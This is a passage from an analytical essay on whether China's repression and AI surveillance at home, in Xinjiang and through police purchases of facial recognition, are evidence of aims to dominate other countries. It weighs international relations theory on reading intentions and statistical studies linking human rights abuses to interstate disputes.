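One of those causes may be a tougher policy towards minorities in general. From about 2011, some Chinese scholars argued that strong ethnic identities had helped to break up the Soviet Union, and that China should merge its ethnic groups into a single national identity. Nicholas Bequelin, a former Asia director at Amnesty International, gives a version of this explanation in *Shooting the Suns*, published in The Ideas Letter. He calls Xinjiang a colonial setting, where the state is trying to erase the distinct culture and religion of people it sees as potential separatists.

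The aim of assimilating minorities explains the content of re-education better than fear of terrorist attacks does. It also explains why the authorities have put pressure on minorities with no jihadist links. Tibet had a dense network of police stations and a surveillance grid before Xinjiang did, and in 2020 authorities in Inner Mongolia switched the teaching of several school subjects from Mongolian to Mandarin. But the pressure to assimilate had been building for years, so it doesn't explain the sudden turn to mass detention.

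Individual leaders fit the timing better. Chen Quanguo, who had run Tibet for the Party, took over Xinjiang in August 2016, and mass detention followed within months. But the central leadership chose him knowing his methods, so his appointment may have resulted from the change in strategy. Officials in Xinjiang kept buying surveillance equipment after he left at the end of 2021, so the system evidently did not depend on him. Xi's role is harder to isolate because he has been in charge throughout.

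Economic plans may have given the government another reason to want order in Xinjiang. The region borders eight countries and carries pipelines and railways into Central Asia, and in 2013 Xi launched the Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of trade routes and construction abroad. But protecting trade is a poor explanation for mass detention, since locking up a large part of the workforce is itself expensive.

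Fear of losing control and a wish to remake society can lead to the same policy, because an official who believes that a separate culture breeds separatism will attack the culture for the sake of security. In Xinjiang the state has clearly tried to remake people. But it has tried hardest with groups whose loyalty it doubts, inside territory it already rules. That is weak evidence that it would try the same in Brazil or France.

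If Greitens, Lee and Yazici are right, the argument from repression is weaker, because part of what looks like a fixed disposition was a response to particular events. But foreigners would still have some cause for concern, because a government that sees part of the danger in Bangkok and Syria has a reason to act there too.

### When police buy facial recognition

Xinjiang is the extreme case, and the Party's motives there may not explain the cameras in Shanghai. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), four economists from MIT, Harvard and the London School of Economics, studied the whole country in *AI-tocracy*. They asked whether unrest leads local police to buy facial recognition, whether the purchases reduce later unrest, and whether the companies that win the contracts become more innovative.

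The researchers combined three sets of records. The first was a list of 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database that extracts events from news reports. The database classed these incidents as protests, demands or threats. The second was almost three million government contracts signed between 2013 and 2019, which the researchers searched for any won by the 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies they had identified. Only 1,095 of these companies (14%) had won a public security contract. The third listed the software products that facial-recognition companies had registered with the government, including companies that had won no contracts.

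Police bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a unit below the province, usually a city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of variation, police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. That was less than one extra contract for about 18 more incidents, compared with an average of 1.7 contracts a quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly just before the unrest, and the effect faded in later quarters.

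A booming city might have both more protests and more money for cameras, so the economists also used the weather to isolate the effect of unrest. A thunderstorm can keep protesters at home, and the police have no control over the weather. On days when there was unrest elsewhere in China, local weather helped predict whether a prefecture would have unrest too. Using only the variation in unrest predicted this way, the economists got a larger estimate, between 0.35 and 0.38. Bad weather can also hurt the local economy, but the result held when they controlled for local income and government revenue.

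Measuring whether the technology works was harder, because police buy it in the places most prone to unrest. Beraja and colleagues compared how much unrest rose in different prefectures when the weather favoured it. Where the police had accumulated one standard deviation more facial recognition, such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest, though the margin of error in their basic calculation runs from almost no reduction to about half. The reduction was at least half where police had bought both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras, while cameras alone made no difference. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, which suggests that the reduction came from police use and not just from modern, well-run local government.

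The finding fits a government that fears unrest, but it does not establish that motive. Beraja and colleagues label a purchase "politically motivated" if police made it after a quarter of above-median unrest, and they acknowledge that they cannot observe motive directly. Their incidents include demands for material aid and threats of boycotts, which need not challenge the Party's rule. Police in a democracy might also buy cameras after a riot. Police purchases of the technology grew steadily across China from 2013, so fighting crime, managing traffic or larger budgets could explain much of the total, even if unrest explains some local surges.

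Career incentives could also matter. Chinese officials advance by meeting measurable targets, as Bequelin points out in The Ideas Letter, and a new camera system is an easy way for them to show superiors that they have responded to a protest. The economists considered whether the purchases were only for show and found signs that they were not. Police forces that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits took desk jobs, which suggests that the forces had reorganised their work around the technology.

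The study also found that in the two years after winning its first contract of this kind, a company produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. Some of these were commercial products with no government use. These companies were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies whose first contract came from another part of the government in a place with similar unrest. That is a large difference, since hardly any of the companies exported at all.

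Profit therefore looks more like a result of domestic control than its cause, though the companies that benefit have good reason to encourage more of it. Even if the Party watches its people for purely domestic reasons, spending on surveillance can leave China with better AI and more foreign customers. This would give China more power to act abroad, whether or not the Party became more inclined to use it.

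Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI, or that its AI industry rests mainly on repression. They studied only facial recognition and could not tell whether progress there came at the expense of other research. Their data predate the language models that police have since adopted. The main limitation of this evidence for judging foreign ambition is that a Party planning world domination and a Party that only wanted to stay in office would both want to suppress protests. The evidence is therefore about equally likely in either case.

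### A single idea of security

In The Ideas Letter, Bequelin traces the Party's fear of unrest to 1989, when mass protests nearly brought it down, and to the collapse of the Soviet Union two years later. Party leaders concluded that they had to detect grievances before these turned into political challenges. They see society as naturally unstable and speak of "managing" it to prevent chaos. Bequelin adds that the state wanted to monitor society as well as repress it, and that imperial dynasties had organised households into units for tax and control long before the Party existed.

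This is the interpretation of an experienced observer, and Bequelin does not test it against rival explanations. It does explain why censors leave pockets of dissent online and regularly fail to stop bursts of national anger over corruption or unsafe food, which a simple wish for total control would not. In his account, the Party tolerates this because China needs some openness to catch up in science, and because the Party's real aim is to stop such moments from growing into a lasting memory of resistance.

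Xi turned the fear into a doctrine in April 2014, when he introduced the Comprehensive National Security Concept (often "Holistic" in official translations). It treats threats from inside and outside China as parts of the same problem, so a protest in Sichuan and a hostile foreign navy are both national security matters. A 2015 law defines national security as a condition in which the state's political power, its territory, the people's welfare and other major interests are free from danger at home and abroad.

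The government set out its concept of national security at length in a white paper in May 2025. According to the official summary in China Daily (2025), people's security is the "ultimate goal" and political security "the fundamental task". Political security is the "root" of the whole in the translation in the Jamestown Foundation's *White Paper Offers Chinese Wisdom at the Crossroads of History*. In official usage, political security means above all the Party's leadership and the socialist system. On this view, the people's security depends on the Party staying in power.

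China's concept of national security now extends well beyond armies and police. The Tribune's *China's new national security, White paper reveals paranoia* lists the economy, science, public health, cyberspace and AI among the fields it covers, with AI and biosecurity among the newer threats, and concludes that the concept is mostly about the survival of the Party and its ideology. Treating AI as a security threat gives officials a reason to control it within China and to worry about who leads in it, but that is not a plan to use AI against other countries.

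One can read this doctrine as defensive. A government whose fundamental task is to stay in power has a great deal to lose from a war, since defeat or economic collapse could bring it down, and conquered foreigners would be one more population to fear. China's internet censorship fits this reading. The Party has mostly blocked foreign content, which is far easier than controlling the foreigners who write it. Its territorial compromises with neighbours during unrest at home also fit.

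In the white paper, the Chinese government (2025) says it opposes "overstretching the concept of national security" and rejects coercion in the name of security. This is very weak evidence of its motives, because a government planning to coerce its neighbours would say the same. Its own concept of national security is also already stretched a long way, running from biosecurity to ideology.

The less comforting reading is that this idea of safety has no natural geographic limit. If anything that might weaken the Party counts as a threat, threats can come from anywhere, including an exile's newspaper, a foreign social network, or a successful Chinese-speaking democracy in Taiwan. Removing one would still leave others further away. ORCA's *Unpacking China's New White Paper on National Security* says the white paper combines the priority of political security with a strategy to shape regional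 and global security arrangements. The strategy includes the Global Security Initiative, Xi's 2022 proposal for new international principles on security.

The government is therefore open about wanting influence beyond its borders. This is modest evidence of ambition, because every large power tries to shape the rules that other states follow. The doctrine should make a reader noticeably more confident that the Party will pursue its critics abroad, and somewhat more confident that it will help friendly governments resist the kind of upheaval it fears at home. It is weak evidence that the Party wants to dominate the world.

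The two readings differ most over how much the Party would sacrifice to remove a distant threat. Its conduct at home cannot settle this, because repression there requires comparatively little sacrifice. The Party commands the police, the courts and the army, and the people it represses, unlike other countries, have no armed forces of their own.

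## Can conduct at home reveal a government's intentions abroad?

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether one government can work out what another wants. The question matters to them because of the security dilemma. When a state builds up its forces only to keep itself safe, its neighbours cannot tell that this is its only aim, so they arm in response. Two states with little to fight over can become enemies this way.

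Most of the debate concerns armies, treaties and trade. Some optimists also treat a state's conduct at home as a clue to its intentions, but the best-known recent pessimist says it is no guide to them.

### What makes a signal informative

The American political scientist Andrew Kydd made a well-known case for optimism in "Sheep in Sheep's Clothing" (*Security Studies*, 1997). The sheep of the title are security seekers, states that want to keep what they have and be safe, not expand. Kydd argued that security seekers do not fight each other, because they can show each other that security is all they want. He thought observers should look at a state's ideology and its treatment of minorities, as well as its military policy and its conduct towards weak neighbours.

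An action is evidence of a state's intentions only if a state with the opposite intentions would be less likely to take it. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) explains that a signal is credible only if a state that is pretending would lose something by sending it, though an honest state need not lose anything. Any would-be conqueror can promise peace, so the promise is almost worthless as evidence. Scrapping half its tanks would set a conqueror back much further than a state with no plans to attack.

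Kydd has suggested that ideology can also reveal intentions. If a leader publicly embraces pacifism, supporters may punish him for starting a war later, which matters only to a leader who might want one. Yoder sees two problems. First, the commitment also restrains the leader against countries that really are hostile, so even a peaceful leader may avoid it. Second, publics often prefer toughness. In survey experiments, people punish leaders less for breaking a reassurance than for backing down from a threat, or not at all. The mechanism looks even weaker in China, where citizens cannot vote the leader out and censors control much of what they read. This is another reason to give little weight to the Party's declarations of peaceful intent.

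A government's treatment of minorities could be informative for a different reason. A minority is usually too weak to retaliate, so a government that treats it decently is passing up a chance to dominate people at little risk. This restraint should be more common among governments that have little taste for domination. Harsh treatment is not necessarily equally strong evidence that a government has such a taste.

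An invented example shows how large this difference can be. Suppose half of all rising autocracies are security seekers and half are expansionist, and the two types behave as follows.

| Action | Security seekers that take it | Expansionist states that take it | Chance that a state which takes it is a security seeker | Chance that a state which does not is expansionist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating with stronger powers while weak | 90% | 80% | 53% | 67% |
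| Making deep cuts to its offensive forces | 50% | 10% | 83% | 64% |
| Legalising opposition parties | 5% | 1% | 83% | 51% |

Legalising opposition parties would be as reassuring as deep military cuts, because security seekers are five times as likely as other states to do either. But refusing to legalise them reveals almost nothing, since nearly all ruling parties refuse. Legalisation would put their power at risk, whatever they want abroad. Yoder similarly argues that peaceful states often avoid signalling military restraint because the available signals would leave them more exposed to attack, which makes them harder to distinguish from other states.

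China's censorship, its ban on rival parties and its monitoring of protesters belong in the bottom row of the table. The mass internment in Xinjiang is different, because most one-party states have stayed in power without interning hundreds of thousands of people from a minority. If China's conduct at home contains evidence of wider ambition, the internment is more likely to provide it than the surveillance.

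### Rosato's pessimism

Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, argued against the optimists in "The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers", an article in the winter 2014/15 issue of *International Security*, and in a 2021 book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*. In the book, he calls his theory "intentions pessimism". Great powers, he argues, can rarely, if ever, be confident that other great powers are benign, because the information they would need is so hard to get.

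Irfan (2023), reviewing Sebastian Rosato's *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, sets out the argument that a government's intentions are hard to know. Intentions exist in the minds of a few leaders, who have strong reasons to hide them. Governments publish many strategies and military doctrines, but these are second-hand evidence and may be deceptive. Even someone who knew a leader's intentions today could not know how they would change, which Rosato calls the problem of the future. Knowing a country's ideology, type of government, culture or religion does not solve either problem.

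Rosato tests the theory on five cases in which great powers supposedly came to trust each other, including Germany and Russia in Bismarck's time, Britain and the United States around 1900, and the superpowers at the end of the Cold War. He finds that the governments remained acutely uncertain about each other in all five. Britain stopped competing with the United States because it lacked the resources to be strong everywhere at once, and trust played little part in that decision.

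These cases are a sensible choice because they are where his theory looked most likely to fail. Irfan is impressed by the book but doubts that the Soviet Union was still a great power by the end. He also asks how the intentions of several individuals add up to the intention of a state. That objection seems less serious for China, where Xi Jinping has so much authority. But his authority also makes China's future intentions harder to predict, since so much depends on whether he changes his mind and who replaces him.

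Charles Glaser, Mark Haas, John Owen and Kydd himself replied to Rosato's article, and *International Security* published their replies with Rosato's rejoinder as *Correspondence* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015). They were continuing an old disagreement. According to *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, an earlier article in the same journal, "offensive realists" say that states cannot know each other's motives, while "defensive realists" answer that a state can reveal its motives by changing its military posture. Glaser had long agreed with the defensive realists. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) quotes Glaser's argument that a military build-up can convince an adversary that a state wants to expand for reasons other than security.

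Haas summarises a separate argument that democratic institutions constrain leaders, make their decisions visible and expose them to punishment for breaking their word. Yarhi-Milo describes the theory that this makes a democracy's benign intentions easier to recognise. If the theory is right, China would struggle to show that its intentions were benign even if its leaders had no ambitions abroad. Foreigners cannot watch the Party's leaders debate, and no independent court or parliament can stop them. But this secrecy leaves outsiders with less evidence of either benign or hostile intentions, so it is a reason to remain unsure about China and only weak evidence that China is hostile.

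The two sides also seem to use different standards. Rosato asks whether a government can be confident about another's intentions. He may be right that nobody can be sure, but evidence about intentions can still help someone estimate the chance that China seeks dominance. Evidence that moves the estimate from 10% to 18% is useful, even though it leaves a lot of doubt. Rosato's standard makes more sense for a defence ministry, which may decide that even a 10% chance of a hostile China is too high to ignore.

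Rosato's pessimism is a problem for both sides of the argument about AI. If a state's internal characteristics are no guide to its intentions, surveillance in Xinjiang cannot show that China wants to dominate other countries. China's official statements and its restraint so far are also not enough for anyone to be confident that it is benign. Rosato expects mistrust between the United States and China to continue, and his theory gives no reason to expect this to improve if China became democratic. A reader who accepts the theory has reason to worry about Chinese AI, but would have the same reason however the Party treated its citizens.

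### Hiding large aims while weak

A weak state with large aims may behave much like a state with small aims until it grows strong. Yoder explains that this is especially likely when a state is rising, because stronger powers can punish it for aggression while it is weak, and cooperating with them lets it keep growing. An expansionist state therefore has good reason to be patient, and its good behaviour today is a poor guide to what it will do once the others can no longer stop it.

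One of his examples is China in the early 2000s. It had not yet done much to challenge the American-led order, but some observers pointed out that a hostile China would also have cooperated, to avoid containment and keep its economy growing. The United States hedged by competing in some areas without going to war. China's reluctance to pay for global public goods was just as ambiguous, since it might have wanted to replace the existing order or been content to let the Americans pay for it. In the late nineteenth century, Britain similarly could not tell whether a rising, protectionist United States shared its preference for open trade.

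In models of how states conceal their aims, the greediest states make their demands early because they want so much that they will accept the opposition this provokes. Decades of restraint are therefore some evidence against the most reckless kind of expansionism, but hardly any against the patient kind.

China has reason to exaggerate its willingness to fight over Taiwan, because it wants others to believe that it would, but elsewhere it has reason to play down its aims. Yoder argues that a rising state's threats nonetheless tend to be more credible than its reassurances, because a state that will fight for something now will be even more willing once it is stronger, while a state that cooperates now may stop.

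China's more recent behaviour is also hard to interpret. According to one letter in an exchange in *International Security* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026), China has become more active and more tolerant of risk as its capabilities have grown, as shown by open clashes with its neighbours. One would expect this if China had been hiding its aims, but also if its aims had grown, or if it had always openly wanted the same disputed territory and was now strong enough to press for it.

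### Does conduct at home avoid the problem?

Conduct at home has an advantage as evidence. No stronger power has been able to tell the Party how to treat the people of Xinjiang, so its behaviour there is much closer to what it does when nobody can stop it. The repression is also unlikely to be meant to impress foreigners, because the Party denies the abuses and would have preferred foreigners not to know how its police data system there worked.

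The best case for treating Xinjiang as evidence about foreign policy is probably that Uyghurs are already unable to resist the Chinese government. The argument about AI concerns a future in which other countries might be in the same position. Few are today, so China's current diplomacy may be weak evidence of how it would treat them then. If a government treats powerless people brutally whoever they are, its treatment of a powerless minority is more relevant than its treatment of a country such as France, which can resist it.

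Repression can reflect a government's real goals and still concern only the people being repressed, so it may not show how the government would treat others. Yoder uses the term "issue ambiguity" for a version of this problem, in which observers see what a state does but cannot tell which of its goals the action serves, and so cannot tell what it implies about the issues they care about. Mass detention in Xinjiang shows that the Party places a very high value on controlling the region, but not how much it would give up to control a distant country.

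Research on how states treat minorities gives another reason for caution. Han and Mylonas argue that a multiethnic state's treatment of each group depends heavily on whether the group appears to have a foreign patron. The state is likely to repress a group backed by an enemy and tends to accommodate one backed by an ally. Ahsan Butt makes a similar argument in *Security and Separatism in the Contemporary World*, the concluding chapter of his book *Secession and Security*. He argues that whether a state coerces separatists depends on whether it expects a war after they leave, either with the new country or with existing rivals.

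Neither theory fits Xinjiang perfectly, because Chinese leaders feared militant networks there more than a hostile government backing the minority. But both theories imply that the same government could be harsh to one minority and lenient to another, depending on its fears about other countries. Harshness would then be better evidence of those fears, which security seekers also have, than of a general desire to dominate.

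This is only partly reassuring, since frightened governments also start wars. It also makes it harder to link repression to aggression, because a state with dangerous neighbours may both repress more and fight more, even if neither causes the other.

Conduct at home is harder to fake than a diplomatic promise, but a government can still show visiting delegations a tidy mosque and keep them away from a camp. Apparent tolerance in a closed country is therefore weaker evidence than well-documented repression. This matters less for China, because leaked files and the police's own software have already revealed much of what the government does at home.

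### How people make the inference

Ordinary people treat repression as a sign of danger. In "Human Rights and Public Support for War" (*Journal of Politics*, 2020), the American political scientists Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks reported survey experiments in the United States and Britain. They described a hypothetical country and varied its human rights record at random. People were more willing to attack the country if it violated human rights, partly because they found it more threatening and partly because they had fewer moral qualms about attacking it.

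In a September 2023 repeat of the experiment, 4,002 American adults read about a country that would have its first nuclear bomb within six months and whose motives were unclear. Half read that it imprisoned or tortured some of its citizens for their beliefs, and half read that it did not. Support for bombing its nuclear sites was 10.6 percentage points higher in the first group (47.9%) than in the second (37.3%).

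Every version of the scenario described the country as a democracy, so respondents were not simply reacting to the word "dictatorship". Half of them were also told that the country had a military alliance with the United States. The alliance reduced support for an attack only slightly, and on the main measure the reduction could have been due to chance. Human rights abuses had about the same effect whether or not the country was an ally.

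An alliance with the United States seems like better evidence of a country's intentions towards Americans than its treatment of prisoners, so many respondents may be giving repression too much weight. But the 10.6 points reflect moral judgement as well as fear, so they do not measure how much more threatening the country seemed. The experiment also concerned a weaker country with a new bomb, which is very different from a rival superpower with advanced AI.

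Leaders have more information than survey respondents but do not necessarily use it better. Yarhi-Milo studied how British leaders judged Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and how American leaders judged the Soviet Union during the Carter administration and Reagan's second term. She drew on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and on interviews with former officials.

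Yarhi-Milo was testing what she calls the selective attention thesis. It predicts that leaders will rely on their existing expectations and their own theories of how states behave. They will also favour vivid information, which is personal, concrete and emotionally engaging, such as an impression from a face-to-face meeting. They may overlook a costly signal because it is dull. Intelligence agencies will concentrate on counting weapons, which is what they do best. She found strong support for this thesis and mixed support for the rival ideas that observers rely mainly on an adversary's military capabilities or on its costly actions.

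Yarhi-Milo's cases do not show leaders inferring foreign aims from repression. She found that the adversary's ideology played no direct role in their assessments, although she did not test this systematically. Her work is relevant to China more generally, because vividness and expectations affect how people judge evidence. Software that raises an alarm when it detects a Uyghur face is more vivid than a border treaty, even if China gave up more in the treaty and the treaty is better evidence of its foreign policy. Someone who already distrusts the Party can explain away a concession as a trick, and her thesis predicts that hawks will do so.

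Vivid impressions can reassure people as well as alarm them. After first meeting Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain believed that Hitler would keep his word. Anyone who had crudely inferred from the persecution of German Jews that Hitler was a danger to the rest of Europe would have predicted his conduct better.

A biased inference can still be correct. Yarhi-Milo chose not to assess whether the leaders she studied were right, and the survey experiments cannot show whether repressive countries are more dangerous. But bias makes other people's alarm weaker evidence, especially when they have all seen the same reports from Xinjiang. Checking the inference requires knowing how repressive governments have treated other countries, including little-known governments whose prisons never made the news.

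## Are governments that repress at home more aggressive abroad?

In *Human Rights and National Security* (2004), the American international lawyer William Burke-White called a state's human rights record "a telling indicator" of its propensity for aggression. He based this on the major international conflicts between 1990 and 2003, and wanted the United States to use such records to identify future aggressors.

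He counted a state as an aggressor if it sent forces into another state's territory without the excuse of self-defence or the backing of the UN Security Council. This excluded the 1991 Gulf War and the 2001 American attack on Afghanistan. The remaining cases were Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, the war in Congo from 1998 (which drew in Rwanda, Uganda, Burundi and Angola), the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea, Serbia's campaign in Kosovo, and the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. Apart from the United States and its partners, every aggressor on the list seriously abused its own people. Freedom House, an American organisation that grades countries from 1 (most free) to 7 (least free), gave Iraq a 7 for both political rights and civil liberties in 1990.

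Some of these cases support Burke-White's theory less than they seem to. Kosovo was part of Yugoslavia, so Serbia's campaign there counts as both the repression at home and the aggression abroad. He calls the 2003 invasion of Iraq "a hard case" because two free countries started it. He argues that it fits anyway, since they attacked an abusive state and partly justified the war on human rights grounds. By that standard, nearly any attack by a free country on a dictatorship can support the theory, and only an attack by one rights-respecting state on another would count against it.

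Burke-White also started with wars and examined the states that began them, which leaves out abusive states that attacked nobody. He accepts that such states exist. He thought Algeria was too weak to be a threat, and that Saudi Arabia was strong enough but probably lacked the resolve. He says the period had too few conflicts to prove a statistical correlation, and that his method could not separate the effect of human rights from other influences such as economic development.

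Events since 2004 offer a rough test of his rule. He inferred from Russian abuses in Chechnya that at least part of the Russian military was a threat to neighbouring states, and Russia went on to invade Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014 and 2022. He also named Belarus, Zimbabwe and Sudan as "prime candidates" for regional aggression. Belarus let Russia invade Ukraine from its territory and Sudan fought border clashes with South Sudan, but Zimbabwe has attacked no neighbour. He doubted that Saudi Arabia would fight, but it began bombing Yemen in 2015, though at the request of Yemen's recognised government. His predictions did fairly well overall, but Russia's large army and old claims on its neighbours would have marked it as a threat even without any information about Chechnya.

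Burke-White suggests two causes. The first is institutional. Where people can speak freely, more of them have some say in whether the country fights, and a government that respects rights cannot force people at gunpoint to fight or work for the war. The second is belief. People who think everyone has rights will be reluctant to bomb foreigners, unless they believe the bombing would rescue those foreigners.

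Both causes explain why a government that respects rights might hold back, but not why a repressive government would attack. For China, the theory implies that few people could stop the Party's leaders from starting a war if they wanted one. This isn't enough to support the argument about AI, which depends on the claim that repression reveals a wish to control people. A lack of restraints also can't explain why a repressive state is peaceful in one decade and goes to war in another.

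### What the statistics show

Other researchers have done some of the statistical work that Burke-White called for. Most of them study militarized interstate disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another, from threats that are never carried out to full-scale war. To measure repression, researchers generally use the Political Terror Scale and the Cingranelli-Richards dataset, which Weissbrodt and Finnegan describe in *Human Rights Conditions* as the two most common scales. Both convert the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department into numbers and focus on killings, disappearances, torture and political imprisonment.

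In *Human Rights Rogues in Interstate Disputes, 1980–2001*, Caprioli and Trumbore (2006) combined violations of this kind with discrimination against women and ethnic groups to build an index of "human rights rogues". They found that rogues were more likely than other states to become involved in militarized disputes, and in violent disputes specifically. They attribute this to governments carrying norms of violence and inequality at home into their foreign policy.

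This is close to the inference that people draw about China, and the index covers the ethnic discrimination that makes Xinjiang stand out. But a state can become involved in a dispute because another state attacks it. Discrimination can also lead to conflict for reasons unrelated to norms. In an earlier article, *Ethnic Discrimination and Interstate Violence* (2003), Caprioli and Trumbore noted that discrimination can provoke an ethnic rebellion, and that rebellions often lead to conflict between states. A government might then clash with a neighbour that shelters the rebels, without wanting to rule anyone new.

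In *The Human Rights Peace*, Sobek, Abouharb and Ingram (2006) studied all pairs of states from 1980 to 2001. They found that conflict was less likely when both states respected human rights, even after controlling for democracy and its influence on a state's human rights record. This helps to separate the effect of respecting rights from that of holding elections, but the finding is about pairs in which both states respect rights. If an abusive state and a respectful one have a dispute, either could be at fault.

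*Shared Human Rights Norms and Military Conflict* (Peterson and Graham, 2011) used data from 1981 to 2001 on physical integrity rights, meaning protection from abuses such as torture and killing. It found that a state was most likely to start a conflict when the two sides' records were very different. Pairs of states that both respected these rights were the most peaceful, but pairs of abusers were also relatively peaceful, though somewhat less so. This complicates the idea that violence at home simply spills over borders, which would make two abusive states the most dangerous combination. Peterson and Graham suggest that governments with similar practices have less to quarrel about.

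For China, this would mean more friction with the United States or Japan than with other repressive governments. That may alarm American readers, but it fits poorly with a general desire to dominate other countries, which would give China no reason to spare dictatorships. It is also consistent with the freer state causing some of the friction.

The political scientist Charli Carpenter reviewed all three studies in Duck of Minerva's *The Constructivist Peace* (2012). She found them promising but wanted others to replicate them, partly because the studies used different and imperfect measures of human rights. They also cover almost exactly the same two decades, so they largely analyze the same wars and should not count as three independent pieces of evidence.

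A later test, *Rogue states and territorial disputes* (Mitchell and Trumbore, 2014), used two datasets on territorial claims. States with worse scores on discrimination and repression were more likely to challenge another state's territory, with the chance rising by up to 500%. The importance of that increase depends on how common such claims are. If one pair of states in 1,000 acquired a new claim in a typical year, an increase of 500% would mean six in 1,000. Governments can also pursue a claim for decades through legal arguments and maps without invading.

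### How large is the effect?

In *Repression and International Conflict*, a master's report at the University of Texas, Calla Hummel (2014) studied 166 countries from 1976 to 2004, with 4,482 observations that each covered one country in one year. She measured repression on the five-point Political Terror Scale, where 1 means that political murder and torture are virtually absent and 5 means that every citizen is at risk. To reduce the chance that she was measuring war's effect on repression, she compared each year's disputes with repression in the year before.

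Each extra point of repression multiplied a state's odds of starting a dispute by about 1.18, controlling for civil war, military capability, number of borders and type of government. The average chance of starting one in a given year was 27%. One more point of repression would raise that to about 30%, and two would raise it to about 34%. The type of government made no significant difference, so being an autocracy did not in itself predict starting disputes.

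Her raw counts allow a rough estimate of the likelihood ratio. Extremely repressive governments, those scoring 4 or more, made up about 15% of the sample. Extreme repression preceded about 25% of the observations in which a state started a dispute, compared with about 11% of the rest. The ratio is therefore about 2.2, before adjusting for other differences between the countries.

Even this modest figure is somewhat uncertain. Hummel's data contain 1,212 observations of states that started disputes and only 154 of states that were targets, although every dispute has a target. She attributes the gap to states joining together to attack another state, but it is so wide that she may have coded many states that only took part in a dispute as having started it. More than half of her observations also lacked at least one piece of information, which she estimated with a standard statistical technique.

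The same oddity casts doubt on Hummel's most surprising result, that extra repression roughly halved a state's odds of being a target. She thinks foreign enemies see brutality at home as a sign that a government is willing to use force. When she counted disputes a state started together with those in which it was a target, the link between repression and conflict was weak, and with full controls it could have been due to chance. That fits poorly with Caprioli and Trumbore's finding that abusive states are more often involved in conflict.

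Hummel also describes a 2000 study in which Andrew Enterline and Kristian Gleditsch treated repression and foreign conflict as two options open to leaders facing instability at home. They found that leaders repressed more when they faced more domestic threats, but that the decision to repress was independent of the decision to enter a conflict abroad. Hummel replies that repression often comes first, so it would not show up as a simultaneous choice. Her own results were mostly stable across several dozen versions of the analysis, but repression had no significant effect in one version that used a different list of international crises.

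These studies suggest that governments that repress at home are probably slightly more aggressive abroad. Most of the studies find a link in that direction, and it remains after controlling for democracy. But nobody has found that repressive states generally attack their neighbours.

### From the average state to China

Part of the link may come from war causing repression, since governments at war have both a motive and an excuse to lock up their critics. Weissbrodt and Finnegan summarise a 1994 study by Steven Poe and Neal Tate, which covered 153 countries from 1980 to 1987 and found that democracy and armed conflict had the strongest effects on abuses such as torture, killing and political imprisonment. But Kopp, Reeder and Wright point out in *International Conflict Involvement, Domestic Repression, and the Escalation of Civil Conflict* that a state with its army abroad may have fewer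 resources for repression at home.

Comparing disputes with the previous year's repression only partly solves this, because leaders often know that a war is coming. Hummel argues that some governments silence opponents to prepare for war, and Iraq carried out executions as it prepared to invade Iran in 1980. Such a crackdown is a useful warning sign, but it comes shortly before a war, whereas China's surveillance has grown over decades without one.

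Civil war is a bigger problem for the comparison. The gravest human rights abuses tend to occur in armed conflict, according to Weissbrodt and Finnegan, and other conditions, such as poverty, may contribute to both the abuses and the conflict. Many of the most repressive governments in these datasets were probably fighting rebels at home, and such fighting can cross borders. These governments are a poor comparison for China, which is severely repressive but firmly controls its territory and is not fighting rebels.

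Evidence on civil war also suggests caution about causes. *Do human rights violations increase the risk of civil war?* (Skarstad and Strand, 2016) found that physical abuses and violations of economic and social rights raised the risk, while other violations of civil and political rights mattered little. But Humphreys's survey of that research, *Human rights and conflict*, concludes that the correlations across countries are very strong but there is little strong evidence of causation. Researchers have done less work on the link between repression and wars with other states, and the causal evidence there is unlikely to be better.

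The scales also miss much of what makes China's system distinctive. They would count the internment camps in Xinjiang as political imprisonment, but they would not count facial recognition cameras, censored chatbots or neighbours who report on families. A government that deters protest with good surveillance may need to shoot and torture fewer people, so its score could improve as its control tightened. The scale is also coarse: Hummel gives both the United States and Russia as examples of countries that score 3. None of these studies tests whether surveillance predicts aggression.

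The averages in these studies are also hard to apply to a country as large as China, because they come mainly from small and medium-sized states, most of which could threaten only their neighbours. The list of great powers that scholars of war commonly use includes only nine countries since 1815: Austria-Hungary, Britain, China, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Russia and the United States. In the period the studies cover, the only severely repressive great powers were China and, for part of it, the Soviet Union.

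Great powers also get into many disputes whatever their politics, because they have more borders, more allies and larger navies. Hummel found that military capability and the number of borders both predicted starting disputes. China's great size and many neighbours are already enough reason to expect it to use threats in its region. Its repression at home should raise that expectation only slightly.

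Too few states have ever tried to dominate the world for anyone to calculate how much more often repressive ones do so. The ratio of 2.2 for starting disputes is only weak evidence about this much larger ambition, because in most disputes the states involved want something limited, such as a strip of border or the release of a ship.

### Conquerors, empires and closed countries

People who argue about China usually cite historical examples. Those who think repressive governments are more aggressive abroad mention Hitler and Stalin, and critics mention the British Empire or the war in Iraq. Both sides tend to leave out police states that were not aggressive abroad.

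| State | Conduct at home | Conduct abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Nazi Germany, 1933–45 | Dictatorship, concentration camps, then genocide | Conquered most of continental Europe |
| Soviet Union under Stalin | Mass executions and labour camps | Annexed the Baltic states and imposed communist rule on much of eastern Europe |
| Soviet Union, 1953–85 | Censorship and political prisoners, but far less killing | Invaded Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan |
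| Britain at the height of its empire | Elected parliament and a largely free press | Ruled about a quarter of the world's people |
| United States since the 1840s | Elections and a free press, alongside slavery until 1865 and legal segregation until the 1960s | Took about half of Mexico's territory, ruled the Philippines, helped to overthrow governments in Iran and Guatemala, and invaded Iraq |
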